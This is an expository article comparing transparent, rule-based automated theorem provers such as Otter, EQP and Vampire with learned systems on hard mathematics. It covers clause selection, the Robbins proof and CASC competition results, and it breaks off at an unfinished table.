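# Can transparent formal reasoners stay competitive with learned systems on hard mathematics?

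## What makes a theorem prover transparent, and how to test whether it is competitive

An automated theorem prover is a program that takes axioms and a conjecture and searches for a proof without human help. Computer scientists have written such programs since the 1950s. In the early ones, programmers wrote the rules for every decision in the search, including which formulas to combine next, which to discard, and when to stop. Researchers later replaced more and more of these rules with ones fitted to data, at first using simple statistics and in recent years neural networks, which nobody can understand by reading the numbers inside them. This raises the question of whether a prover with a fully readable search can still keep up on hard mathematics.

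Whether transparent formal reasoners can compete with learned systems depends partly on the branch of mathematics. In their review *AI for Mathematics*, Ju and Dong (2026) say that combinatorial explosion held back most early rule-based methods, because the number of possible paths grows exponentially as proofs get longer. But they report that two very different systems reach gold-medal level in Olympiad geometry. In Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry2, a language model proposes the extra points that a proof needs, while HAGeo picks such points using only hand-written heuristics.

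Competing provers can also combine transparent and learned parts. Vampire won every division of CASC, the yearly competition of automated provers, in both 2025 and 2026, according to TU Wien Informatics' *World Champions in Trustworthy Software & AI* (2026). The 2025 version chose what to work on next by readable rules, while the 2026 version adds a neural network that can take over that choice entirely, according to the developers' descriptions in Sutcliffe (2026), *Proceedings of the 13th IJCAR ATP System Competition (CASC-J13)*. A run log from the competition day, on the website of TPTP (2026), the standard library of test problems for provers, includes a trained model file among the settings of a Vampire strategy. The 2026 victory is therefore weaker evidence than the 2025 one that readable search is competitive.

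### Proofs, provers and kernels

A formal statement is a sentence in an artificial language with a fixed grammar, and a formal proof is a list of such statements in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. Suppose the axioms are that 0 is even, and that if x is even, so is x + 2. The conjecture is that (0 + 2) + 2 is even. Most provers for first-order logic (the standard logic of "for all" and "there is") work on clauses, statements of the form "A or B or not C", and argue by contradiction. They start from the axioms and the denial of the conjecture:

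1. 0 is even.
2. x is not even, or x + 2 is even.
3. (0 + 2) + 2 is not even.

Lines 2 and 3 give "0 + 2 is not even". Combining this with line 2 gives "0 is not even", which contradicts line 1 and completes the proof.

The logic doesn't force a prover to take this route, though. It can also combine line 2 with a copy of itself to get "x is not even, or (x + 2) + 2 is even", then do the same for 6, 8 and 10, forever. All of these clauses follow from the axioms, but almost none of them help. Provers such as Vampire and E therefore keep a pile of waiting clauses. They pick one, combine it with every clause they have picked before, and put the results back on the pile. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (Suda, 2025) calls picking the next clause, or clause selection, "arguably the most important choice point" in this kind of prover. A perfect selector would pick only clauses that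 end up in the proof, as *Learning Guided Automated Reasoning* (Blaauwbroek, Cerna and colleagues, 2024) points out, so the prover would no longer need to search.

In a proof assistant such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq (formerly Coq), people write proofs and the machine checks them. They usually write tactics, short commands that generate the elementary steps. A small part of the software, the kernel, then checks each step, so trust in the result depends on the kernel. A faulty proof fails unless the kernel itself has a flaw, even if a tactic contains a bug or comes from a neural network that nobody understands. Some automated provers also use a kernel. Twee, a prover for equations, attaches a certified proof object to every rule it adopts. It runs its kernel only when it adopts a rule, so the checking slows the prover only slightly.

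### Three meanings of "transparent"

People who call a prover transparent may mean that its proofs are checkable, so an independent program can confirm every line. They may mean that its search is readable, with the rules behind each decision written in a form a person can follow. Or they may mean that its success is intelligible, so someone who studies the run learns why this search found a proof and why the theorem holds.

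A system can have some of these properties without the others. A SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula of true-or-false variables can be made true, can answer a combinatorial question with a proof far too large for anyone to read. The proof is checkable and the solver's rules are readable, but the success is not intelligible. A proof that a language model writes and Lean accepts is only checkable. The reader may well understand the finished argument, but the reason the model tried one lemma rather than another is hidden in its weights.

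Even a small network can be hard to explain. Chvalovský, Suda and Urban (2026), in *Teaching Vampire New Tricks*, trained networks for Vampire with about 250,000 weights each, tiny by current standards. The networks did badly on problems from unfamiliar sources. The researchers examined how each of their networks had scored the clauses in individual problems, but found no single dominant explanation for the poor results.

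Readable rules do not guarantee that a prover's success will be intelligible either, even on a modest scale. Notes from the Equational Theories Project, a collaboration that worked out which simple algebraic laws imply which others, give an example under the heading *ATPs usage*. Prover9, an older prover by the logician William McCune, found a proof after several hours, and better options cut the time to 0.2 seconds. Both runs followed fixed rules throughout, but someone reading those rules could hardly have predicted that one setting would be tens of thousands of times faster.

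A transparent reasoner is a system whose every search decision follows from written rules that a person can read. This readable search distinguishes it from learned systems. Checkable proofs no longer do, since neural systems produce them too, and intelligibility depends too much on who is reading to serve as the criterion.

### Where learning enters

A learned heuristic is a rule for choosing the next step that somebody fitted to data. It can take over quite different jobs:

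- **Choosing premises.** A large library holds tens of thousands of facts, and a prover drowns if it gets them all. Hand-written filters such as SInE start from the symbols in the conjecture and add facts that share rare symbols with it. The Mizar Proof Advisor, an early learned alternative, used a naive Bayes classifier. It estimated from past proofs how likely a fact was to help with a goal containing certain symbols.
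- **Choosing a strategy.** A strategy is one fixed configuration of a prover's options, and most strong provers run a portfolio of them on each problem. Learning can decide which ones to run, in what order and for how long.
- **Selecting clauses.** A typical readable rule takes the oldest waiting clause every fifth or sixth time and the lightest one otherwise. A learned selector trains on earlier runs, with the clauses that ended up in proofs as good examples and the other selected clauses as bad ones.
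- **Inventing lemmas or constructions.** In *Planning to Hammer* (2026), a language model proposes intermediate lemmas for Rocq theorems, 1.72 per theorem on average, and conventional automation proves 69% of them directly. The extra points in AlphaGeometry2 belong here as well. A learned part can also judge lemmas that something else produced, as in *Lemmas* (2023).
- **Writing whole proofs.** A language model writes a complete proof and the kernel accepts or rejects it, often over thousands of attempts.

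The learned part can range from a few tuned numbers to a model with billions of weights. The system descriptions in Sutcliffe's proceedings cover much of that range. Twee scores candidate equations by one fixed formula and does not adjust its strategy to the problem. E's developer, Stephan Schulz, tested about 1,615 strategies on TPTP problems and kept 420. A greedy procedure then used the results to build schedules for each broad class of problem. This is already fitting to data, but anyone can print the schedule and follow it. A 2026 revision of Prover9 orders its 96 strategies with a decision tree that tests features such as the number of clauses and the presence of equality. The tree has 147 nodes, so a patient person could work through it on paper.

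The next cases are less clear. Drodi guides clause selection with a support vector machine, a classifier that here uses simple features such as the number of arguments a function takes. *ENIGMA-NG* (2019) gave E gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Each tree is readable, but the sum is much harder to read. Neural networks are opaque by any reasonable standard.

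A theorem prover is transparent if a person can read the rules it uses, even if those rules were learned. Nearly every strong prover has had some of its settings fitted to test problems, so sorting provers into hand-written and learned is not a good way to identify the transparent ones.

### Equal hardware and equal time

The simplest way to test whether a theorem prover is competitive is to give each system the same problems, machine and time limit, and count the problems it solves. CASC does this. In 2026, every system ran on the same eight-core processors with at least two minutes per problem, and Sutcliffe ranked the systems by how many problems they solved with an acceptable proof or model.

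Provers have to be compared on equal time, because good advice can take more time to produce than it saves. MaLeCoP, an early learned prover, showed that good guidance could avoid 90% of the inferences, but its advice came from a slow external program, so counting inferences alone overstates the benefit. Blaauwbroek and colleagues report a similar pattern for tactics in proof assistants, where slower neural predictors struggle to beat simple, fast ones in a fair comparison.

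Language models make equal compute much harder to arrange. Their scores usually come as pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts succeeds. *FATE* (2025), a set of algebra benchmarks, estimates it by drawing n attempts per problem, counting the c correct ones, and averaging

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

over the problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the chance that k attempts picked at random from the n are all failures. With 64 attempts and one success, a problem contributes 1.6% to pass@1 and 100% to pass@64. OpenAI's o3 model scored 24.8% on the FATE-M problems with one attempt and 51.3% with 64, so a table that leaves out k tells the reader very little.

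Even at the same k, two systems can use very different amounts of compute. *FATE* approximates compute as model size times average output length times number of attempts, and leaves out closed models because their makers do not disclose the sizes. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that its model with 4 billion weights solved 89.8% of miniF2F, a benchmark of competition-style problems, in 2,048 attempts, while a DeepSeek model with 671 billion weights solved 88.9% in 8,192 attempts. By *FATE*'s formula, if the two write equally long answers, the larger model used about 670 times as much compute. This overstates the gap, since the DeepSeek model uses only part of its weights for each word. For systems that search through a tree of partial proofs, the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) concludes that budgets generally cannot be converted to pass@k. There is also no agreed way to convert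 between a language model's attempts and Vampire's seconds on a processor.

Training on the test problems can also inflate scores. TPTP is public, and developers of both readable and neural provers tune on it. The CASC organisers therefore release the new TPTP version only after the competition has started, favour new problems until they make up half of each category, and shuffle the formulas. They also forbid stored information about individual problems and require any machine learning to generalise. On problems exported from Rocq, Chvalovský and colleagues' network increased the number that Vampire solved by 248.3% on the training set and by 93.5% on unseen problems from separate packages. On problems from the Mizar library, where they split one collection at random, the two figures were 113.4% and 101.0%. They suspect that the gap is wider for Rocq because the training and test problems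 were more strictly separated.

### Problems that only one side solves

Two provers that solve the same number of problems may solve different ones, in which case a user gains by running both. CASC therefore also reports each system's "state-of-the-art contribution". For each problem the system solves, excluding those that every system solves, Sutcliffe calculates the fraction of systems that fail on it. The contribution is the average of these fractions.

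Such figures depend on how much effort went into running the prover. The *ATPs usage* notes list problems that Prover9 solved and Vampire did not, "with the configurations we tried". Janota (2025), in *Experimental Results for Vampire on the Equational Theories Project*, later found that Vampire can prove every true implication in the main project.

Comparisons can also rest on very few theorems. *Direct Optimization of Generators for Search in Automated Theorem Proving* (2026) compares a newly trained proof generator with a control at the same search budget on 57 theorems. The new generator solved six that the control did not, and the control solved one that the new generator did not. That is a gain of 8.8 percentage points, but if the two were equally good, a split at least this lopsided would occur one time in eight.

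### What the learned part adds

The cleanest experiment runs one prover with and without its learned part, keeping everything else equal. Suda did this with Vampire in 2025, and the network improved performance on unseen TPTP problems by 20%. This is good evidence that the network helps, but the gain is over a single strategy, and people who want to solve hard problems run Vampire with more than one.

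The measured gain from adding a network can vary several-fold with the choice of baseline. In *How Much Should This Symbol Weigh?*, Bártek and Suda (2023) used a network only to set symbol weights in Vampire. The resulting strategy gained 6.6% over one that weighted all symbols equally, but 2.1% over a variant that took the goal into account. In a larger study, Chvalovský and colleagues automatically tuned Vampire's ordinary options without a network, producing a single strategy that solved 9,265 TPTP problems, against 8,574 for the default. They then trained a network for each of five tuned strategies. This improved the strategies by 24.0% on average, but the five with networks together solved only 13.9% more problems than the five without. After 20 days of automated search for further strategies, a portfolio that could use both kinds covered 4.1% more problems than one limited to strategies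 without networks.

So much of what the network found, some other readable strategy would have found too, given time. With roughly ten seconds per problem the combined portfolio was still 12.2% ahead, which matters a good deal to somebody waiting at a keyboard. (The networks had trained on these same TPTP problems, and the plain strategies had been tuned on them, so neither side's figure is a forecast for new ones.)

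The choice of problems matters as much as the baseline. When Chvalovský and colleagues tested a network on a family of problems it had not trained on, it typically did worse than Vampire without a network. They suspect that the networks mostly learn to handle the way a particular tool writes out its problems. A single network trained on all four families nearly matched the networks trained on just one, so broader training can reduce this weakness, but the tester's choice of family can still largely determine which system wins. The standard benchmarks also favor some systems over others. TPTP problems come in the format that first-order provers read, and CASC normally leaves out those that no known system has solved. MiniF2F has become a standard benchmark for language models, and at scores above 90% it has little room left to distinguish between strong systems.

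### Open problems

Mathematicians care about open problems, and the solutions cannot be in the training data. Successes on these problems show what a method can do, but they are poor evidence of how often it succeeds, because people choose which problems to attack, budgets vary widely or remain secret, and failures mostly go unreported. The Equational Theories Project is a rare exception because it posed a complete family of research questions, so a success rate can be calculated over the whole family. Vampire proved all the true implications in it and refuted the vast majority of the false ones.

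## Proof search by fixed rules, 1956 to 1996

The theorem prover Vampire still relies heavily on methods from 1956 to 1996. The provers of that period show what readable search could do before learned heuristics became common, although an expert usually adjusted their settings by hand.

### From the Logic Theorist to resolution

In 1955 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that looked for proofs of simple theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the logical foundations of mathematics. They thought a systematic search through the consequences of the axioms was hopeless, and compared it to looking for one object by examining everything in the British Museum. Their program instead used rules of thumb, which they thought resembled the way people solve problems. In 1956 Simon predicted that computers would prove new mathematical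 theorems within ten years.

Systematic search did better than they expected. Beeson recounts in *The Mechanization of Mathematics* that the logician Hao Wang soon wrote a program that proved all 400 of the treatise's theorems in the pure logic of "for all" and "there is". Programs that imitated human thought ultimately could not compete with this kind of search, whose rules were readable but not ones a mathematician would follow.

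Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no program can decide, for every conjecture, whether it follows from given axioms. A systematic search can still find a proof whenever one exists, given enough time and memory, but it may run forever if there is none.

Most provers came to search by resolution, which J. A. Robinson published in 1965. In its simplest form, resolution takes the clauses "p or r" and "not p or q" and derives "r or q". Clauses usually contain variables, so the prover first has to make the two copies of p match. An algorithm called unification finds the most general values that do this. Take two facts about whole numbers:

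1. x does not divide y, or y does not divide z, or x divides z.
2. w divides w·v.

Unification matches "x divides y" with line 2 by setting x to w and y to w·v. The matched parts cancel, leaving "w·v does not divide z, or w divides z". In one step, the prover has derived a lemma about all numbers without trying 2, 3 and 4 in turn. Robinson proved that if a set of clauses is contradictory, resolution can always derive the empty clause, which has no alternatives and so cannot be true.

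This guarantee doesn't limit how long the search takes. If a prover starts with three axioms and combines all its formulas with one another in each round, Beeson estimates that in the worst case the number of formulas roughly squares each round and reaches about 2^128 after seven rounds. Yet Otter, the prover that William McCune wrote at Argonne National Laboratory, often found proofs thirty rounds deep, which it could do only by leaving out almost all the possible formulas.

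### Turning equations into rules

Equations make the explosion worse because a prover can use each one in both directions. With x = e·x, it can rewrite x as e·x, then as e·(e·x), and so on. In 1970, Donald Knuth and Peter Bendix published a remedy that gives each equation a direction, usually from the heavier side to the lighter, and uses it only that way. Their method also looks for new equations that make the set of rules complete.

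Groups are the standard example. A group has a multiplication, a neutral element e and an inverse i(x) for each element x, with three axioms:

- e·x = x
- i(x)·x = e
- (x·y)·z = x·(y·z)

Read from left to right, these rules can simplify (i(a)·a)·b in two ways. The inverse rule gives e·b, which becomes b. The bracketing rule gives i(a)·(a·b), which the rules can't simplify further. The two results must be equal, so the method adds the missing rule i(x)·(x·y) = y and looks for the next such conflict. For groups, it stops with ten rules, including i(i(x)) = x and i(x·y) = i(y)·i(x). A program can then decide whether any equation holds in all groups by simplifying both sides as far as possible and comparing them. For instance, i(a·i(b)) becomes i(i(b))·i(a) and then b·i(a), so i(a·i(b)) = b·i(a) in every group.

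Knuth and Bendix's method, called completion, doesn't always stop. It also has trouble with x·y = y·x, since neither side is heavier and the rule can swap two terms back and forth forever. At about the same time, George Robinson and Larry Wos introduced paramodulation, which replaces equals by equals inside clauses that may contain other statements too. Unlike completion, paramodulation originally allowed replacement in either direction. Around 1990, Leo Bachmair and Harald Ganzinger combined the two in superposition, the calculus behind the provers Vampire and E. Superposition replaces only the larger side of an equation by the smaller one, and only in the largest parts of a clause.

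Such ordering restrictions prevent some inferences. The prover can also delete redundant clauses, which avoids any further inferences from them. If it has "x·e = x", it can delete the special case "a·e = a". It can also delete an equation whose two sides simplify to the same term. Bachmair and Ganzinger proved that a prover can restrict inferences and delete clauses in these ways and still find a proof whenever one exists, as long as every clause it deletes follows from smaller clauses that it keeps.

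Better rules of this kind could greatly shorten a search. One example is the theorem that a ring (a system with addition and multiplication) must be commutative if x³ = x for every x. Provers needed ten hours to find its 52-step proof until 1988, when, by Beeson's account, a prover called RRL did it in two minutes.

### The given-clause loop

A prover also has to decide what to work on next. McCune (2003), in *OTTER 3.3 Reference Manual*, describes the loop that most of its successors still use in some form. It divides the clauses into a passive set, whose members are waiting, and an active set, whose members the prover has already combined with each other. (Otter's own names for these are "sos" and "usable".) The loop runs as follows:

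1. If the passive set is empty, stop without a proof.
2. Pick the best passive clause, the "given clause", and move it to the active set.
3. Make every allowed inference between the given clause and the active clauses.
4. Simplify each new clause with the known equations. Discard it if it is trivially true, a special case of a known clause, or heavier than a limit the user has set.
5. If a new clause is empty or directly contradicts a known one, print the proof and stop.
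6. Put the remaining new clauses in the passive set, use them to simplify or delete older clauses, and return to step 1.

The prover combines two clauses only when both are in the active set, so users often wonder why it hasn't made an obvious inference from clauses it already has. If passive clauses could take part, the prover would derive the same conclusion twice, once when it picked each parent. Otter and its successor Prover9 (2009), which later became a fixed reference point at CASC, can still use passive clauses to simplify new ones. Other provers use only active clauses for that, which saves work on clauses they may never pick.

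"Best" in step 2 usually means lightest, where a clause's weight is the number of symbols in it. Light clauses tend to apply in more places and have lighter descendants. But a proof may need a heavy clause, and the number of possible lighter clauses grows exponentially with weight. Otter could therefore pick the lightest clause most of the time and the oldest one at regular intervals, as Prover9's *Selecting the Given Clause* (2009) explains. The fixed proportion between the two is called the age-weight ratio. If every fifth pick goes by age, a clause with n older clauses ahead of it waits for at most 5(n + 1) picks, whatever its weight. Neural networks later took over this choice.

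The user could restrict the search further with the "set of support", a strategy that Wos and colleagues developed in the 1960s. General axioms start in the active set, while the special assumptions of the theorem and the denial of its conclusion start in the passive set. The prover then never combines two general axioms, so it avoids deriving many true but irrelevant results in group theory.

### A worked example

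The problem that led Wos to this strategy was beyond provers in 1962. It asks for a proof that a group is commutative if x·x = e for every x. Each element is then its own inverse, so the input needs only four lines:

1. e·x = x
2. x·x = e
3. (x·y)·z = x·(y·z)
4. a·b ≠ b·a

The last line states that the conclusion is false for some pair of elements a and b. A line's weight here is the number of letters in it. All four lines start in the passive set, and the prover always picks the lightest, choosing the older line if there is a tie.

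It picks lines 1, 2 and 4 first, and they produce nothing new. Then it has to take the rebracketing rule, line 3, which weighs six. Combining it with x·x = e gives two equations:

5. x·(x·y) = y
6. x·(y·(x·y)) = e

Line 5 comes from rewriting (x·x)·y in two ways, and line 6 comes from rebracketing (x·y)·(x·y) = e. The prover picks line 5, the lighter of the two, and obtains:

7. x·e = x
8. x·(y·(x·(y·z))) = z

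It picks line 7, which only produces equations that simplify to something trivial. Line 6 is next, at five letters, and gives:

9. x·(y·(z·(x·(y·z)))) = e
10. x·(y·x) = y

Line 10 makes line 6 redundant. Simplifying y·(x·y) to x turns line 6 into x·x = e, which the prover already has. The prover then picks line 10 and combines it with line 5. Together they rewrite x·(x·(y·x)) to both x·y and y·x, so x·y = y·x. This contradicts line 4 and completes the proof.

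The order of selection changes with the ratio:

| Selection rule | Lines picked, in order | Picks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the lightest | 1, 2, 4, 3, 5, 7, 6, 10 | 8 |
| Always the oldest | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 | 10 |
| Oldest and lightest in turn | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 6, 10 | 8 |
| Always the lightest, with lines 1 and 3 active from the start | 2, 4, 5, 7, 6, 10 | 6 |

Picking by age alone adds two picks, lines 8 and 9. Neither line appears in the proof, and combining them with line 3 produces still longer equations, of eight and nine letters. The extra picks hardly matter in a problem this small, but in a long search useless clauses produce more useless clauses, and a different ratio can determine whether the prover finishes.

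Examples like this also show that these provers suited mathematics with a few short axioms about one kind of object. Other mathematics was much harder for them. Beeson reports on a master's thesis that went through about 150 exercises on rings in an algebra textbook. Only 14 translated directly into the first-order language of rings, and Otter could prove all 14. Most of the others involved subrings, maps between rings, or whole numbers. Lagrange's theorem says that the size of any subgroup of a finite group divides the size of the group. Its usual proof is very short, but as late as 2003 no prover had found one. Geometry had specialised methods, such as Wu's, which turned the problems into algebra.

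### The Robbins problem

The best-known success of this period came on an open problem that fitted the provers' strengths almost perfectly. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to define it. With + for "or" and n for "not", the first two say that the order and the bracketing of a sum make no difference. The third is

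n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x

Herbert Robbins then conjectured that a slightly simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Every Boolean algebra satisfies this equation. The question was whether every system that satisfies it and the first two equations is Boolean. Robbins and Huntington could not find a proof. The logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to students and colleagues, and they could not find one either. Every finite Robbins algebra is Boolean, so any counterexample would have to be infinite.

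Steve Winker brought the problem to Argonne in 1979. Wos suggested adding assumptions and seeing which would make a Robbins algebra Boolean. Winker asked what this would tell a mathematician. "Nothing," Wos replied, according to Obermiller (1997). "But as a gambler it tells you a lot." Argonne's provers quickly showed that an assumption such as x + x = x was enough. Winker then used ideas from the provers' searches to prove by hand that a much weaker assumption was enough, namely that the algebra contains some elements C and D with n(C + D) = n(C).

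McCune returned to the problem in 1996 with EQP, a new prover for equations. Sums are awkward for an ordinary prover because the first two axioms allow it to write a sum of four different terms in 120 ways. EQP built both axioms into unification, so it could treat all these forms as one, but two sums could then match in a huge number of ways. *Automated Reasoning Methods Used to Prove the Robbins Conjecture* (Hurd, 2004) gives the example of x + x + x and y + z + u + v, which have 1,044,569 possible matches. McCune added a heuristic that kept only the simplest matches, 139 in this case, though this could in principle block every route to a proof.

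On October 10, 1996, EQP derived Winker's condition from the Robbins equation. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the search took about eight days on an RS/6000 processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. McCune had set the weight limit to 70 and the ratio to 1, so EQP alternated between picking by weight and picking by age. EQP could not yet write out a proof in enough detail for independent checking, so McCune used its proof to guide Otter to another proof of the same theorem. A very simple program then checked every step of Otter's proof.

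### What mathematicians made of the proof

The result reached the front page of the *New York Times* that December. The proof was fifteen lines long, so people could check it by hand, and it caused none of the dispute that had followed the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem in 1976. Robbins, then 81, was thrilled. Wos told Obermiller that other mathematicians had become defensive because they did not want to feel obsolete. Beeson recalls some discussion of whether people had tried hard enough to solve the problem themselves, but it was generally short because none of the would-be critics could find a proof.

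The theorem mattered less than how it was found. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications, to the size of axiom systems, and no practical ones. People could read EQP's search and check its proof, but neither made the theorem intelligible. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, which draws on an article by McCune, concludes that careful study of EQP's proofs had given little insight into the problem. All the proofs known in 2000 still derived from them. Kauffman (2001), in *The Robbins problem*, was more hopeful and argued that a change of notation makes the proof understandable to people, though this took human work after EQP had found the proof.

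Others later rebuilt the argument in proof assistants. For example, *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras* (Grabowski, 2001) does so in Mizar, and *A Complete Proof of the Robbins Conjecture* (Doty, 2010) does so in Isabelle. These proofs leave no serious doubt that the theorem is true.

### How much the expert contributed

EQP found the proof without help during the run, but people had done a good deal of work beforehand. McCune wrote that the job took more than "giving the conjecture and pushing a button" (quoted in Marciszewski, 1997, *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem*). The user ran a search, looked at the output, adjusted the parameters and ran another search.

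Encyclopedia of Mathematics reports that the proof came after fourteen searches of several days each, which took about five weeks of computer time in total. The successful search took eight days, so finding the right settings multiplied the computer time by a little over four. That is not much computer time for a problem that had been open for six decades. A script could have run the same fourteen searches unattended, but it would have needed the list of settings, which McCune chose using long experience and by watching how earlier searches behaved. A blind search through all the options might have taken far longer.

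Winker's lemma was less important than it first seemed. It gave EQP an easier target, but McCune reports in *Solution of the Robbins Problem* that EQP also derived Huntington's equation directly in a later search. Several searches eventually succeeded, so the result did not depend on one lucky combination of parameters.

The larger human contribution was probably the design of EQP. Its treatment of sums and its heuristic for limiting the matches addressed difficulties that people had seen in earlier attempts. While the Robbins problem was still open, McCune had also compared search strategies on a set of equational theorems, as described in *33 Basic Test Problems* (McCune, 1997). This is a kind of learning from data, except that a person did the learning and wrote the result down as rules and settings.

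Otter depended on its users in much the same way. Its manual describes its automatic mode mainly as a useful first attempt, and in most work a user chose the inference rules and tried again after a failure. Beeson calls running Otter "more of an art than a science" and notes that a non-expert would probably fail to reproduce its hardest proofs without the experts' input files. The successes of this period are therefore good evidence that readable rules can solve hard problems in equational algebra, but weaker evidence of what such rules can do without an expert to set them up.

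Some researchers were already trying to automate part of the expert's job. *Waldmeister* (Buch and Hillenbrand, 1996), a report on a new completion-based prover, mentions efforts to make provers learn from their previous runs.

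## The yearly prover competition, 1996 to 2025

Researchers in automated reasoning held the first CASC, a contest between provers, at their annual conference in 1996, the year EQP proved the Robbins conjecture. It has taken place every year since. Otter won the division for purely equational problems that year, and Waldmeister won it every year from 1997 until 2011, according to the list of winners in TPTP's *The CADE ATP System Competition*. The rules forbid human help during a run. Experts tune their provers beforehand, but nobody can adjust the weight limit after watching a search fail, as McCune did with EQP.

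### How CASC works

Geoff Sutcliffe of the University of Miami organises the competition and takes most of its problems from TPTP, which first appeared in November 1993. CASC-30 took place in Stuttgart on July 30, 2025, with nineteen systems, as Sutcliffe (2026), in *The CADE-30 Automated Theorem Proving System Competition*, reports. (One of them always gives up at once, so that no other prover has to come last.)

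The systems compete in divisions because a prover for equations can't read a problem in a richer logic. CASC-30 had eight divisions. The best-known division covers first-order theorems from many kinds of mathematics and other subjects. The unit equality division, the successor of the one Otter won, uses only problems whose axioms are single equations, like the Robbins problem. Other divisions cover arithmetic, higher-order logic (which can also say "for all functions"), problems that reduce to true-or-false variables, and false conjectures, for which the prover must describe a counterexample. One division takes its problems from the proof assistant Isabelle. In the "I Challenge yoU" division, entrants supply theorems they expect their own system to prove and the others to miss.

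Sutcliffe gives every TPTP problem a difficulty rating, and *Things you Can't do With a Vampire* (Sutcliffe, 2016) explains the calculation. He first drops any prover if some other prover solves every problem it solves. The rating is the fraction of the remaining provers that fail on the problem. If eight provers remain and six of them fail, the rating is 0.75. Ratings range from 0, when all the remaining provers succeed, to 1, when none does. CASC normally uses problems rated from 0.21 to 0.99, since the others would hardly distinguish the systems.

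Besides shuffling the formulas, the organisers remove the comments from TPTP problems and reverse some equations at random. They leave the Isabelle problems unchanged so that provers can exploit any natural structure in them. Before the competition, they also give each prover some false conjectures. If a prover "proves" one, its developers have to repair or withdraw the prover.

The Isabelle division has a tighter time limit than the others, between 15 and 90 seconds, which is about as long as a proof assistant can usefully run one attempt. The limit applies to total processor time, so extra cores don't help.

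In 2024, the requirement to print an acceptable proof or counterexample decided the division for problems with false conjectures. Vampire 4.9 solved 107 of the 150 problems and iProver solved 85, but TPTP's results list no acceptable counterexamples from Vampire, so iProver won.

Systems in the demonstration division run on the same problems but are not ranked. The division includes systems that need special hardware or belong to an organiser. The previous year's winners also run there, an arrangement Sutcliffe (2018) introduced to ensure that a new system wins. The 2009 version of Prover9 runs there every year.

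### What the scores leave out

A score of 90% at CASC doesn't mean that a prover can prove 90% of theorems of some natural kind, because a problem's eligibility depends on a rating based on what existing provers have done. This rule leaves out nearly every problem that none of them has solved. If an entrant submits a system early and it solves one of these problems, the problem's rating falls below 1 and it becomes eligible. The competition also leaves out mathematics that nobody has written in TPTP's format.

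Scores from different years are hard to compare too, because the problems change. Otter 3.2 solved 43 of 90 first-order problems in 2001, according to TPTP, and 10 of 70 in 2002. A prover can also look worse because its rivals have improved. Once most of them solve a problem, the problem's rating drops below 0.21 and the competition stops using it, so an old prover can no longer earn credit for solving it.

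The preference for new problems also gives only limited protection against tuning, because there are often few new problems to choose from. *TPTP v9.1.0* (Sutcliffe, 2025) announced the new version of the library on the day of CASC-30, but only 43 of that year's 500 first-order problems were new, and none of the 300 equational ones. In 2024 neither division had any new problems. Developers could therefore test their provers on most of the problems in advance.

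CASC compares only its entrants. None of the nineteen systems in 2025 was a language model, so the results can't show how Vampire would do against one.

### The record before 2025

This table gives the best ranked result in two divisions at five competitions, with the older prover that served as a reference point in first-order logic:

| Year | First-order theorems | Otter or Prover9 on the same problems | Unit equality |
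|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | E-SETHEO, 75 of 90 | Otter, 43 | Waldmeister, 69 of 90 |
| 2002 | Vampire 5.0, 55 of 70 | Otter, 10 | Waldmeister, 70 of 70 |
| 2023 | Vampire 4.8, 451 of 500 | Prover9, 127 | Twee 2.4.2, 258 of 300 |
| 2024 | Vampire 4.9, 471 of 500 | Prover9, 131 | Vampire 4.9, 265 of 300 |
| 2025 | Vampire 5.0, 455 of 500 | Prover9, 119 | Vampire 5.0, 263 of 300 |

Vampire has won the first-order division every year since 2002, but the name covers several programs. Andrei Voronkov finished the first in 1993. He and others have since rewritten it repeatedly and restarted the version numbers, so Vampire 5.0 from 2002 has little in common with Vampire 5.0 from 2025.

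Vampire, a general prover, was initially poor at pure equations. In 2002 it solved 25 of the 70 problems in that division, while Waldmeister, a specialist, solved all 70 in an average of about three seconds each, according to TPTP's results. Twee, a more recent specialist, won the division from 2021 to 2023, and Vampire first overtook it in 2024.

The comparison with Prover9 is the clearest sign of progress, because both provers run on the same machines, so faster hardware can't explain the gap. In each of the last three years of the table, Vampire solved between 3.5 and 4 times as many first-order problems as Prover9. This ratio somewhat overstates Vampire's advantage, because the rating limits remove the easy problems that both would solve.

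Progress from one year to the next is much less steady. In 2024 Vampire 4.9 solved 471 first-order problems, 101 more than Vampire 4.8. Its developers had built most of its strategy schedules with a new tool, Snake, but had also improved the prover in other ways, so the result doesn't show how much Snake contributed. In 2025 the next version did slightly worse than Vampire 4.9.

### The clean sweep of 2025

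Vampire 5.0 won all eight divisions of CASC-30, which no prover had done before. Its developers mentioned no neural guidance in their entry in TPTP's *Entrants' System Descriptions*. They added neural guidance for the 2026 competition. In the first-order division, Vampire 5.0 solved 455 of the 500 problems, while Vampire 4.9, running unranked as the previous winner, solved 466. E solved 364 and iProver 367, but E came second because it produced more acceptable proofs.

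TU Wien's *Huge success for VAMPIRE* adds that Vampire solved more problems than all its rivals combined. If "combined" means the sum of their scores, TPTP's results contradict this. Vampire solved 2,097 problems over all eight divisions, while E solved 1,540 and iProver 934, a total of 2,474 for those two rivals alone. The claim does hold in the arithmetic and Isabelle divisions, where Vampire had only one ranked rival. "Combined" might instead mean the number of different problems solved by at least one rival, but the published totals aren't detailed enough to check that.

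Vampire's lead also varied widely. The 1,000 Isabelle problems came from people's work in a proof assistant and were run unscrambled, with a tight limit on processor time. Vampire solved 434 of them and E solved 429, including 36 that no other system solved. In the "I Challenge yoU" division, where many problems came from rivals who hoped to defeat Vampire, it solved 69 of 101 and E solved 42.

The few new first-order problems give some idea of how much the provers depend on having seen the library:

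| System | New problems solved, of 43 | Older problems solved, of 457 |
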